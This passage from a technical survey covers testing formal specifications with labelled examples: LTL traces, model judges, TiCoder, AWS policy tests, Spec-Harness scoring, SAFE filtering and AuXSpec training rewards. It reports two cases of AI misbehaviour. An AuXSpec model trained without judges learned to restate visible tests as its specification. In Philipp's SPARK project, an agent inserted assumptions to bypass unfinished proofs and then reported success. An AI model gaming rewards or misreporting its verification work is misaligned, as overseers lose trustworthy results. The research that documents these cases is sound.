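These figures include only requirements whose tests were all valid (35 of the 43 in the last row). They therefore leave out cases where a wrong label would reject a correct specification or accept a wrong one.

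Even with ten tests, GPT-5 exposed every wrong specification for only five requirements. Cunha and Macedo found by exhaustive search that four well-chosen tests would have been enough for most requirements. But their search took the incorrect specifications as input, and a tester doesn't have those in advance. Candidate formulas from several generators can partly make up for this, since they show which mistakes are likely.

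### Model judges

A language model can also judge a whole specification without any examples. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge the specifications it had written for their Verus benchmark this way. Of the 191 that compiled but failed at least one test, it judged 49 (26%) correct, even though each had a concrete counterexample. The figure covers only faulty specifications, so it does not measure how often the model would reject a correct one.

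Saha and colleagues expect a model to do better when it judges one trace at a time, because it can compare a concrete sequence of events with the English and does not have to work out everything a formula implies. This is plausible, and GPT-5's low rate of wrong labels on Alloy tests is consistent with it. But that rate is hard to compare with the error rate on distinguishing traces, because GPT-5 chose its own tests and could choose clear cases, whereas at least two candidates always disagree on a distinguishing trace. The NeuroStar evaluation does not settle the question, because it scores the final formulas and not the judge's individual verdicts.

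### How well people read formulas and traces

Experts could check a formula by reading it, which would make examples unnecessary. The surveys in *Little Tricky Logic* tested how well people do this. The participants were students who had learned LTL in a logic course and researchers who had used it before. They translated short formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and decided whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. These are the shares of wrong answers:

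| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | at least 12% | at least 3% | at least 14% |

The last row is calculated from the paper's counts of answers that showed a particular misconception, so the full error rates may be higher. The most common misconception about traces, held by many students, was that p U q ("p until q") could be true even if q never happened.

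People evidently find it easier to judge a single trace than a formula, and easier to read a formula than to write one. Labelling examples should be easier still in one respect, because the person compares the trace with the English requirement and doesn't need to know LTL. But the survey doesn't measure that task, and the English may itself be ambiguous.

Eight participants misread G(Red → (X ¬Red ∧ XX Red)) as a red light that blinks forever. The formula only constrains what happens after the light comes on, so a light that never comes on also satisfies it. The researchers suggest that participants might have avoided this mistake if the survey had also asked them for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

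In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave people a harder task with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can express time limits and numerical measurements. The 62 participants, 13 of whom reported familiarity with formal methods, looked at specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. They had to say, for each one, whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. If not, they had to say whether the specification allowed a losing plan or no plan at all.

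The participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the 60 specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect to score 50%. Participants called specifications valid more often than not, both when the specifications guaranteed a win and when they were too weak and allowed a losing plan.

Familiarity with formal methods improved the scores somewhat, but participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Rewriting the formula as structured English or a decision tree made no significant difference. Asking a user to approve a formula, even in a more readable notation, therefore gives little protection against a specification that is too weak.

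### Asking users to approve tests

Users can judge whether an output is right for a given input without reading a formula. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a tool that asks programmers to make such judgments to find out which program they want. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) developed TiCoder further and tested it with users in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*.

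A language model first writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program. If p of the remaining programs pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

min(p, f) / max(p, f).

With ten programs, a test that five pass and five fail scores 1, and a test that nine pass and one fails scores 0.11. A test on which all the programs agree scores 0. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score, because when the programs split evenly, either answer from the user eliminates about half of them.

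In one example, a function should recognise "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder prompts the user to say whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". The user wants exactly two sequences and says no, so TiCoder discards the programs that allow three. Users can also answer that the input is illegal, as with the square root of -4. In specification testing, that answer would serve as a negative example for the precondition.

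TiCoder chooses between programs, but the same score would work for specifications, where each candidate would accept or reject the proposed input and output. Its search for questions is less reliable than the search used for temporal formulas. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute distinguishing inputs automatically for a general-purpose language such as Python, so TiCoder depends on the tests that the model happens to write, which may all miss a difference between two programs.

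In a study with 15 programmers, those who used TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge AI-generated code correctly and reported less mental effort. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with four language models and two collections of Python problems. Within five questions, the share of problems whose top-ranked program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average.

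The larger experiment used a simulated user who took every answer from the reference solution and so never made a mistake. Real users make mistakes, and one wrong answer can eliminate all the correct candidates. If a user answered each question correctly 90% of the time, all five answers would be correct in only 59% of sessions. A tool could reduce this risk by ranking candidates lower when they conflict with an answer, instead of deleting them. Checking surprising labels against the requirement could also help, since even carefully written labels can be wrong, like the miscopied tests that Lahiri found.

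### Policy tests in Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers customers a similar way to test formal rules. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a customer's policy, such as a company's rules on leave. The service turns the policy document into logical rules and variables. Language models then translate each chatbot answer into the same variables, and a solver checks the translated answer against the rules. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes two kinds of test.

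The service uses the rules to generate *scenarios*, which are combinations of values that the rules allow, and shows those most likely to be wrong first. In the documentation's example, only full-time employees with at least 12 months of service should get parental leave, but a scenario shows a full-time employee who is eligible after three months. The customer gives it a thumbs down and explains why, and the service proposes a change to the rules for the customer to review. If the customer gives a scenario a thumbs up, the service saves it as a test to check that the rules continue to allow it.

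Every newly generated scenario is one that the rules allow, so it can show that the rules are too weak but not that they are too strong. If the rules wrongly excluded employees with exactly 12 months of service, no scenario would show such an employee as eligible. In the driving-law study, raters saw only traces that the formulas rejected, so they could not see when a formula was too weak.

Question-and-answer tests can fill this gap. The customer writes a question, a possible chatbot answer and the expected verdict. A test for an employee with exactly 12 months of service would fail if the rules excluded that case. These tests also check the translation, for example whether "2 years" becomes 24 months rather than 2.

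Several language models translate each answer. If too few of them agree, the service reports the result as ambiguous and shows the customer the competing interpretations. NeuroStar also treats disagreement between models as a sign of ambiguity, but here the customer resolves it by rewriting the variable descriptions. Since June 2026, the service can also revise these descriptions automatically, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

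AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced that the service can generate the question-and-answer tests from the policy document, so customers no longer have to write them. Each generated test includes the expected verdict, according to AWS's documentation page *AutomatedReasoningPolicyGeneratedTestCase*. This saves work, but the rules and the tests now both come from automated readings of the same document. If both readings contain the same mistake, the rules will pass the tests anyway.

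### When the formula and the test share a misreading

Suppose GPT-5 had written both the specification and the tests for "A professor cannot teach colleagues", and had taken "colleagues" to mean any other professor both times. The specification would wrongly forbid a professor from taking another professor's course. The negative tests would contain such cases, labelled as wrong, so the specification would pass them even though a correct one would fail.

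Tests written by the same model as the specification can still catch slips, such as a missing clause or a reversed implication, because the model is unlikely to repeat a slip in a different notation. It is more likely to repeat a misreading. If a model misread 5% of requirements and its tests always repeated its reading, the tests would miss every misreading. With tests from a separate reader who independently misread 5%, both would misread only 0.25% of requirements.

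Running the same model again does not provide an independent reading. In all three of Cunha and Macedo's runs, GPT-5 misread "colleagues" and took "can" to mean "must". A different model may help more, but many students also misread "colleagues", so models trained on human writing could easily make the same mistake.

NeuroStar reduces the risk by using two families of models, but one of them, Kimi K2.5, also judges the traces. If it misreads a sentence when generating a formula, it may well approve the same misreading when judging. And if all four generators agree on a wrong formula, the difference automata are empty, so there are no traces to judge. Saha and colleagues accept this because they found the generators much more likely to be right together than to make the same mistake. That is a good reason to trust agreement on average, but a tester with only the four matching formulas cannot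 tell whether they are right.

Labels from outside the model avoid this circularity. For example, the contest's own checker labels the Codeforces hacks. Where no such source exists, the model can propose the cases and the person who wrote the requirement can label them. All nine of GPT-5's faulty tests for "colleagues" described situations that the requirement allows but GPT-5 labeled as forbidden, so they would have led a tester to reject a correct specification. Asking the requirement's author whether any one of those situations was allowed could have exposed the misreading.

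## Using example checks to select, repair and train

Besides scoring a finished specification, the two checks can select among candidates, guide a repair, or reward a model during training. In these other uses the examples influence which specification comes out, so passing the same examples afterwards is weaker evidence that it is right. A meaningful final score needs examples that had no such influence:

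| Use of the check | What the generator sees | What must stay hidden for the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | the requirement, and perhaps a few sample cases | the scored cases |
| Filter on candidates | nothing, since the check runs after generation | cases that the filter did not use |
| Feedback for repair | verdicts, scores or failing cases | a second set of cases with different inputs |
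| Training signal | rewards, and often the cases themselves in the prompt | whole problems, together with their cases |

Verus-SpecGym follows the first row because its agents could try three sample cases but not the hidden cases that determined their scores. NeuroStar's refinement loop belongs in the third row because its generators revised their formulas after receiving verdicts on traces.

Filtering candidate specifications with examples can give misleading results even if the generator never sees those examples. Suppose ten candidates are all wrong, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing the examples by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a tester keeps that candidate and reports its result on the same examples, a wrong specification gets a perfect score.

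### Specifications that memorise their examples

A specification overfits if it matches the visible examples without capturing the requirement. Take the largest-element task again, with 3 as the right answer for both [3, 1] and [1, 3], and with 7 and 1 as the respective wrong answers. This specification, where x is the input and y the output, gives all four correct verdicts:

(x = [3, 1] → y = 3) ∧ (x = [1, 3] → y = 3)

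For any other input, neither condition applies, so the specification accepts every output. A program that returns 3 for these two lists and 0 for everything else would verify. Another way to memorise the examples is to permit only the listed pairs:

(x = [3, 1] ∧ y = 3) ∨ (x = [1, 3] ∧ y = 3)

This version also passes the four examples, but it rejects every output for any other input. New examples affect the two versions differently:

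| Specification | [3, 1] gives 5 (wrong, old input) | [5, 2] gives 5 (right, new input) | [5, 2] gives 2 (wrong, new input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised, with "if" | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Memorised, as a list of permitted pairs | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| The result is in the list and at least every element | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The hidden cases need new inputs, because new wrong outputs for the old inputs expose neither version. A new input with a wrong output exposes the first version, and one with a right output exposes the second.

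Daikon, which infers conditions from a program's runs, produces specifications much like the first version. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical result for a function that returns the absolute value of a number: if the input is one of three observed values, the output is one of three observed outputs. Of Daikon's specifications that passed a verifier, 45.6% accepted every correct output in the tests but rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones.

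### Scoring specifications that already verify

Spec-Harness scores specifications for existing Java methods, written in the Java Modeling Language. The generator receives the code, so the method's own behaviour is treated as the intended behaviour. As in Lahiri's approach for Dafny, the tool replaces the method's body with a fixed input and output and calls a verifier. Like the evaluator in Verus-SpecGym, it tries to prove that the specification accepts each case and also that it rejects it, but it leaves a case out of the score if neither proof succeeds.

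The tool reports separate scores for legal inputs, illegal inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs. Misu and colleagues explain why using an example method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a postcondition that was too weak, requiring only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, and a precondition that was too strong, excluding characters such as "+". The verifier accepted this specification. An existing measure, the share of faulty programs that fail to verify, gave it 0.36. Removing the faulty precondition raised the score only to 0.39, so it barely reflected the repair. Separate scores show which part of the specification to change and whether to strengthen or weaken it.

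Misu and colleagues obtained the tests by generating inputs and running the method on them. They scored each specification on five input-output pairs, with up to five altered versions of each output. For example, they replaced an integer with 0 or changed it by 1 or 2. They used inputs on which the method failed as illegal inputs.

They applied the tool to 14,934 specifications that had already verified, for methods from two benchmarks, SpecGenBench and FormalBench. Daikon and another older tool, Houdini, wrote some of them, and six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the rest. The shares in the middle two rows are calculated from the published totals:

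| Result for the verified specification | Share |
|---|---|
| No postcondition, or the model had changed the program | 25.7% |
| Failed to reach 75% on right outputs | 9.1% |
| Reached 75% on right outputs but not on wrong outputs | 29.6% |
| Reached 75% on both | 35.6% |

Nearly two-thirds therefore fell short, mostly because they specified too little. The second row probably overstates the number of wrong postconditions. A verified postcondition holds for every output that the method returns on an allowed input, so those outputs should rarely violate it. Misu and colleagues note that the tool ignores arithmetic overflow and cannot express in-place changes to an array, and both problems lower scores. The row also includes specifications for which every check was inconclusive.

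Wrong preconditions were a serious problem for Houdini, which starts with many template conditions and deletes those the verifier refutes. It had the highest verification rates, 94% and 67% on the two benchmarks. But a verifier assumes preconditions and never refutes them, so Houdini kept contradictory ones. In 91% of its verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid test input.

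The 35.6% figure is a rough estimate. Two experienced Java programmers rated 100 of the specifications, and the 75% threshold agreed with their verdict on 67. The older single measure was available for 55 of the 100, and on those it matched the raters' judgement of completeness more closely than the Spec-Harness score for wrong outputs did. The four scores improve on the older measure more in locating errors than in ranking specifications.

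### Returning the scores for repair

Misu and colleagues then gave the tool to three coding agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex and their own agent VeriAct with gpt-6.1-sol. Every agent could run the verifier and make ten tool calls per task. In half of the runs, it could also request the four scores for its draft. The tool returned only the scores, never the cases, and the final evaluation used a separate set of input-output pairs. These are the results on 120 methods from each benchmark:

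| Agent | Benchmark | Verified and reached 75% on both output scores, without and with feedback | Verified, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SpecGenBench | 52% → 62% | 86% → 74% |
| Codex | SpecGenBench | 60% → 75% | 88% → 88% |
| VeriAct | SpecGenBench | 57% → 63% | 90% → 88% |
| Claude Code | FormalBench-120 | 23% → 28% | 68% → 45% |
| Codex | FormalBench-120 | 25% → 41% | 74% → 69% |
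| VeriAct | FormalBench-120 | 25% → 28% | 87% → 68% |

The feedback raised the share of adequate specifications by 3 to 16 percentage points, but only three of the six gains were statistically significant. These were both gains for Codex and the gain for Claude Code on SpecGenBench. Each agent ran only once per task. In most of the comparisons, fewer specifications passed verification with the feedback, because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove within ten calls. In 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a specification that had reached the target scores but did not pass verification.

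The agents had little chance to memorise the cases, since they saw only scores and requested them about once or twice per task. The gains on new inputs support this. But the same procedure produced both sets of cases, using the same rules for altering outputs. A postcondition that constrained only an integer's remainder when divided by 3 would reject any result off by 1 or 2 but accept one off by 3. Neither set would contain a result off by 3, except where the altered value happened to be 0.

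### Filtering training data for proofs

A filter can also choose the specifications that another model trains on. In *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024) used such a filter in training models to write proofs for Verus. They found fewer than 500 verified Verus files on GitHub, too few for training, so they created their own data with a system called SAFE.

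GPT-4o first converted small programs into 21,398 Rust programs that Verus supports. GPT-4o and then a trained version of the open model DeepSeekCoder wrote specifications for them. SAFE scored each specification by Lahiri's method, using an average of about five correct test cases and 20 altered ones. It kept up to three specifications per program that accepted at least 80% of the correct cases and rejected at least 60% of the altered ones. This left 19,017 specifications, which yielded 9,706 verified programs for training the models.

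The thresholds are deliberately low, partly because GPT wrote some of the test cases and a correct specification might fail a faulty one. Incomplete specifications are also useful at this stage, because a model that is just starting to learn can rarely prove complete ones. But the model learns little from a very weak specification, such as "the result is at least 0" for binary search, because Verus can often prove it without help.

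Lahiri's 2026 position paper credits this filtering with helping a system reach 3.6 times the proof accuracy of GPT-4o used "zero-shot", meaning without worked examples. The position paper calls the system Auto-Verus but cites the SAFE paper. AutoVerus is a different tool, which uses a network of AI agents to write Verus proofs.

The figure comes from a benchmark of 139 tasks with human-written specifications. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, proved 52.52% of them after training with SAFE, with one attempt and one repair. GPT-4o proved 14.39% in two attempts, which gives a ratio of about 3.6. But GPT-4o's prompt contained four worked examples, so the comparison was not zero-shot. With the long prompt that Chen and colleagues wrote to produce SAFE's first proofs, GPT-4o reached 30.93%, which reduces the ratio to 1.7.

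The filter alone does not account for most of this gain, since SAFE also trained the model on thousands of proofs and repairs. In a separate experiment that comes closer to isolating the filter's effect, Chen and colleagues replaced the specifications behind the newest part of the training data with a random, unfiltered selection of the same size. The trained DeepSeekCoder's first-attempt accuracy fell from 43.17% to 30.22%, or from 60 tasks to 42. Of the 18 lost tasks, 16 came from one group of 38 tasks translated from a verification contest. Accuracy did not change on the 78 tasks from MBPP, a collection of basic programming problems. The filter evidently helped, but how much depends heavily on the tasks.

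### Test results as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training favours those that earn a higher reward. An automatic check has to judge every attempt, so proving each test case separately would be slow. Wang and colleagues avoid these proofs in AuXSpec, a system that trains models to write Lean specifications.

Each AuXSpec specification has two postconditions, a declarative one for proofs and an executable one for tests. For example, one problem is to decide whether a list contains a run of at least two neighbouring numbers whose sum is a multiple of k. Under the declarative postcondition, the answer is true exactly when the sum between some start and end position equals n × k for some integer n. Lean cannot run this directly because n has infinitely many possible values. The executable version tries only positions within the list and checks whether k divides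 the sum.

A proof that the two versions agree on every legal input covers all the test cases, but Wang and colleagues leave it out of the reward to save time. They later proved agreement for 99.2% of the specifications that their trained models wrote and that passed the other checks. Even with such a proof, both versions may share a misreading of the problem.

The researchers fixed the test cases before any model wrote a specification. Each of their 3,109 initial problems, from the programming site LeetCode, had nine cases:

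- Three legal inputs had the outputs of a reference solution.
- Three illegal inputs each broke a stated rule, for example with a value just outside the permitted range.
- Three legal inputs had wrong outputs, such as a near miss or the answer to a less restricted version of the problem. The researchers kept such a case only if the reference solution gave a different answer that was not just a reordering.

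For the later training problems from other sites, they excluded any with several accepted answers, since the reference solution gives only one of them.

The generator receives all of these cases, including the negative ones, so their labels influence the specifications it writes. In four of the initial problems, a legal input was labelled as illegal, and the repair step made a correct specification wrong by narrowing its precondition until it rejected that input.

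Wang and colleagues first trained two open models on worked samples, 18,489 for Qwen3.5-9B and 19,492 for Qwen3.8-27B. They then applied reinforcement learning on 8,579 other problems. An attempt earned the full reward of 1 only if it compiled, passed the tests and satisfied several language-model judges. An attempt that failed at an earlier stage earned partial credit, such as 0.1 if it did not compile and 0.2 if it failed a test. Partial credit matters because Qwen3.8-27B solved only 18.7% of the test problems before reinforcement learning, so many groups of attempts would otherwise have earned no reward.

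These are the 2026 results for a single attempt. AuXSpec-Test contains 300 problems that the researchers kept out of training, and VERINA is the Lean benchmark described earlier:

| Model | AuXSpec-Test | VERINA, no test cases in the prompt | VERINA, test cases in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 0.2% | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 58.6% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
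| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 4.5% | 7.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 65.7% | 84.5% | 91.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8% | 69.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 42.1% | 85.1% |

The VERINA column without test cases in the prompt is the most informative, because AuXSpec-Test uses the trained models' own file format, includes the test cases in the prompt, and applies the same kinds of judge as the reward. On VERINA, the larger trained model still leads Claude Opus 5 by about seven points. The best earlier open model for this task, VeriSpecGen, scored 47.6%. The researchers reviewed 100 of the trained models' accepted specifications by hand and confirmed 90. The errors in the other ten were all in the preconditions.

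### Evidence for the defences

The clearest evidence of memorising comes from a version of the smaller AuXSpec model that Wang and colleagues trained without judges. Any specification that passed the visible tests earned the full reward, and the model learned to restate those tests as its specification:

| Measure | Step 100 | Step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, test cases in the prompt | 75.0% | 88.4% |
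| VERINA, no test cases in the prompt | 63.4% | 52.0% |
| AuXSpec-Test, with judges in the scoring | 35.8% | 20.0% |

A tester who looked only at the first row would have seen steady progress. The sign of memorising is that the score in the first row rose while the score in the second fell. A gap between the two rows does not prove memorising, because examples can also clarify an ambiguous requirement, and GPT-5.6 Sol has an even larger gap. Withholding the cases exposed the problem but could not have prevented it, because training still rewarded memorising.

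In training, AuXSpec gives no reward to an attempt that singles out the test inputs, and only 0.1 to a specification that a judge classifies as restating a computation instead of a condition. Without judges, specifications that restate a computation grew from 1.9% of the evaluated attempts at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150, which is good evidence that the judges matter. Fewer than 0.2% of specification attempts in the two main training runs broke the rule against singling out test inputs, but Wang and colleagues did not train a model with only that rule removed, so its effect is unknown.

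Judges cannot replace the tests either. When the researchers removed the tests from the reward and kept the judges, the smaller model solved 24.3% of the AuXSpec-Test specification problems after about 4,100 training problems, compared with 34.9% for the full method at a similar point.

Fresh mutants (newly altered outputs) have the least direct support. The final evaluation in Spec-Harness used altered outputs that the agents' feedback had not covered, and the gains persisted. But the inputs were also new, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The largest-element example suggests that new inputs matter more, because a memorised specification rejects every wrong output for an input it lists.

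## What passing the examples leaves open

Suppose that a specification S has accepted every positive example and rejected every negative one. To conclude that S matches the intent I, a tester needs four premises:

- **Labels:** every positive example is in I, and no negative example is.
- **Verdicts:** the evaluator reports that S accepts an example exactly when S does accept it.
- **Vocabulary:** the propositions and data types in the examples and the specification mean what the requirement means by them.
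- **Coverage:** if S and I differ at all, they differ on at least one of the examples.

The conclusion follows from these assumptions because if S differed from I, S would be wrong about at least one example, and correct labels and verdicts would have shown a failure there. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) take a similar approach to testing programs against formal specifications. They state the assumptions needed to infer correctness from a passed test, and note that the size of the test set depends on how strong those assumptions are.

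Assumptions inside a proof can also produce a wrong verdict. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with its own verifier, GNATprove. When one agent could not complete some proofs, it added statements that made GNATprove assume the missing facts, then reported success.

A specification's data types can, without anyone noticing, exclude values that the real program can encounter. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives a specification for a repair to the plotting library Matplotlib. The specification represents coordinates as exact fractions, but Matplotlib uses floating-point numbers, which include special values for infinity and "not a number". No example written with fractions can test what should happen to those values.

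The coverage premise is the hardest to establish, because it concerns behaviours that nobody has examined.

### Why many specifications fit the same examples

Three propositions can be true or false in 2³ = 8 combinations at each moment, so there are 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ traces with ten moments, or about 1.07 billion. A specification can accept or reject each trace independently. LTLf has a formula for every such choice, because a formula can describe one trace moment by moment and join several descriptions with "or". For traces of this length alone, there are 2 to the power 2³⁰ different specifications, a number with about 323 million digits.

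Each new label halves the number of specifications that still fit. After 1,000 labels, more than 1.07 billion traces remain unlabeled, and any way of labeling them gives a specification that passes all 1,000 examples. Narrowing these to a single specification would require labeling every trace, which would take 34 years at one label per second.

Most of these specifications are long lists of traces that nobody would write, but some are simple. Suppose the intent is F grant, which requires a grant eventually but sets no deadline. Let n be the latest moment at which the first grant occurs in any positive example. The specification "a grant occurs within the first n moments" accepts all the positive examples, and it rejects all the negative ones because they contain no grant. Adding an example whose first grant comes later rules out this deadline but not a longer one. So no finite set of examples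 can separate F grant from all its versions with a deadline, even if the traces are infinite.

*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) finds that for most fragments of LTL, each allowing only certain operators, no finite set of labelled finite traces singles out a formula.

### What random examples would show

Statistics supports a weaker conclusion, that S agrees with I on most behaviours. Suppose a tester draws n behaviours independently at random from those that occur in use, labels them correctly, and finds that S is right about all of them. If S were wrong about a share p of such behaviours, the chance of n passes would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

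p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 78, p is about 3.8%. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that S disagrees with I on at most about 3.8% of behaviours. Lower limits take many more draws:

| Draws, all passed | Upper limit on disagreement at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 78 | 3.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Real test suites rarely meet the conditions for this calculation. *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy* (Fraser and Walkinshaw, 2015) discusses these conditions for probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory that gives bounds of this kind for learned models. The examples must come from random draws with fixed probabilities, which the tester needn't know. Fraser and Walkinshaw point out that test cases are often few and may be hand-picked, for instance to run every branch of a program.

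Codeforces hacks, mutants and distinguishing traces don't meet the conditions either, because people or tools choose them to cause failures. They may well find more errors than random draws, but 78 passes on them don't show what percentage of ordinary cases the specification handles correctly.

The calculation also assumes that the tester fixed S before drawing the examples. If the tester keeps one of ten candidates because it passed the 78 draws, the same confidence requires 10 × (1 − p)⁷⁸ = 0.05, and the limit rises to about 6.6%.

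A useless specification can have a high pass rate even when that rate is valid. Suppose the requirement is G p on traces of ten moments, and the tester draws all traces with equal probability. Only one trace in 1,024 has p true throughout, so the specification "false", which rejects every trace, gives the right verdict on all the others. It would pass every one of 78 draws 93% of the time. Drawing positive and negative examples separately would expose it at the first positive example.

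Even separately drawn examples can miss rare situations. If an emergency vehicle approaches on one drive in 1,000, there is a 92% chance that 78 random drives include no such case, yet that may be when a wrong driving rule does the most harm. In security software, how often an input occurs in ordinary use hardly matters, because an attacker can search for one that the specification gets wrong and submit it every time.

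### Guarantees relative to a set of alternatives

A tester can get a guarantee by limiting the possible intents. Budd and Angluin analysed this for programs in 1982, and *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (Bergadano and Gunetti, 1996) restates their two notions. A test set is *reliable* if a program that agrees with the correct program on every test must agree with it on every input. A test set is *adequate* relative to a set of alternative programs if it distinguishes the program under test from every alternative that is not equivalent to it. If the alternatives include a correct program, an adequate test set is also reliable.

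The same reasoning applies to specifications. The four traces in the section on temporal logic separate G(req → F grant) from the four other formulas there. If the intended formula is one of those five, it must be G(req → F grant), the only one that passes all four examples. If G(req → XF grant) is also a possibility, the examples no longer determine the intended formula, because none of the four traces separates it from G(req → F grant).

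Bergadano and Gunetti give a procedure for building an adequate test set:

1. Start with no tests.
2. Find an alternative that agrees with the program on all the tests so far.
3. Search for an input on which the two differ, and add it to the tests. If no such input exists, discard the alternative as equivalent.
4. Repeat until no alternative is left.

The procedure provably works if there are finitely many alternatives and an algorithm can always decide whether two of them are equivalent. No algorithm can decide this for programs in general, so the implementation searches for a limited time. For LTLf formulas, the automaton search described earlier can decide it. A tester with k different formulas therefore needs at most k − 1 examples to single out the intended one, provided it is among the k.

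That proviso is the weak point, because mutation testing considers only the mutants as alternatives. Testers usually also assume the coupling effect, the idea that tests exposing each fault on its own also expose combinations of faults.

One could instead limit the size of the automaton. Two four-state automata that accept different sets of traces disagree on at least one trace of at most seven moments. With three propositions, there are about 2.4 million traces of up to seven moments. Labelling all of them would identify any intent that a four-state automaton can express, but a requirement in English does not come with a limit on the number of states.

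*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* restores the guarantee for some fragments of LTL by allowing transfinite traces as examples, which continue after infinitely many moments have passed. A trace with infinitely many empty moments followed by a grant satisfies F grant but violates every version with a deadline. With such examples, a finite set can single out any formula in one fragment that has a form of "eventually", "and" and "or", but no negation. No real system produces such a trace, but a user could treat it as a question about whether a grant may come arbitrarily late.

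### Reconstructing a specification from its examples

In 1983, Weyuker proposed another way to judge a test set, by whether the program could be reconstructed from it. A learner receives the test inputs with the program's outputs and infers a program from them. As Bergadano and Gunetti explain, the test set is *program adequate* if the inferred program is equivalent to the original, and *specification adequate* if it is equivalent to the specification.

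This standard is stricter than the usual measures of code coverage. *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy* gives the example of branch adequacy, which only requires the tests to run every branch at least once. Fraser and Walkinshaw describe a program that classifies people by body mass index and wrongly returns "overweight" instead of "normal" for values between 21 and 25. Five tests run every branch and path but miss the fault, and their results aren't enough to work out how height and weight determine the category.

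LTL learning tools make a similar reconstruction possible for temporal formulas. They search for a formula that accepts the positive traces they are given and rejects the negative ones. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. In the positive trace, the robot visits A and then stays in B. In the negative trace, it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. A learner may return A ∧ XG B, which requires the robot to start in A and then stay in B, although the developer only wanted to keep it from getting stuck in R.

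That formula and the four others below all fit both traces, but three new traces separate them:

| Formula | B forever | A, R, then B forever | A and B alternating forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (starts in A) | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| A ∧ XG B (starts in A, then stays in B) | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| G ¬R (never enters R) | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| FG B (eventually stays in B) | accepts | accepts | rejects |
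| GF ¬R (never gets stuck in R) | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The last formula matches the developer's intent. A formula that fits the traces always exists as long as no trace is both positive and negative, so its existence alone is no evidence that it matches the intent. For each pair of a positive and a negative trace, the learner can take a formula that separates the two, then combine these formulas with "and" and "or". The result usually overfits and has no value as a specification.

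More traces from the same system may not rule out a specification that is too weak. For an algorithm that should prevent two processes from being in a critical section at the same time, an existing learner could return a formula that specifies only where the first process starts. That process starts there in every run, so more runs would never refute the formula.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built ATLAS, a learner that lets the user restrict the form of the formula. They asked for an "always" formula with no other temporal operator that mentioned the critical section as much as possible. ATLAS returned G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), which forbids both processes from being in the critical section at the same time.

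Several formulas may fit the examples even when their form is restricted. In a case based on a real voting fraud, a corrupt official entered the booth after a voter had left without confirming, and changed the vote. With the formula restricted to an "always" condition, ATLAS found two that fit all the traces. One allows someone to select a candidate only while the voter is in the booth. The other allows the official in the booth only at the password step, a stronger requirement that keeps the official out once the voter has entered the password.

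The researchers compared ATLAS with an unrestricted learner, Flie, which listed fitting formulas until it reached an intended one. With a limit of 180 seconds per problem, ATLAS solved 113 of 138 problems and Flie solved 35. ATLAS solved all 30 problems about the critical section, while Flie solved 2. The comparison is biased towards ATLAS because its developers chose problems that need restrictions, and Flie's failures were also partly due to slow searching. But Flie often had to pass over other formulas that fitted the traces just as well.

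### Errors that wider tests exposed

FrodoKEM is a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It has several parameter sets of different sizes. In Philipp's project, an AI agent wrote a FrodoKEM routine that always encoded two bits of the message per number, which is right for the smallest parameter set but wrong for the larger ones. The examples didn't catch the error because they all used the smallest set.

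GNATprove completed every required proof, and the program passed the official test vectors for the smallest parameter set. Only the vectors for the larger sets exposed the error. Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the proof was also limited to run-time errors, such as overflow and out-of-bounds array access. It did not establish that FrodoKEM computed the right result.

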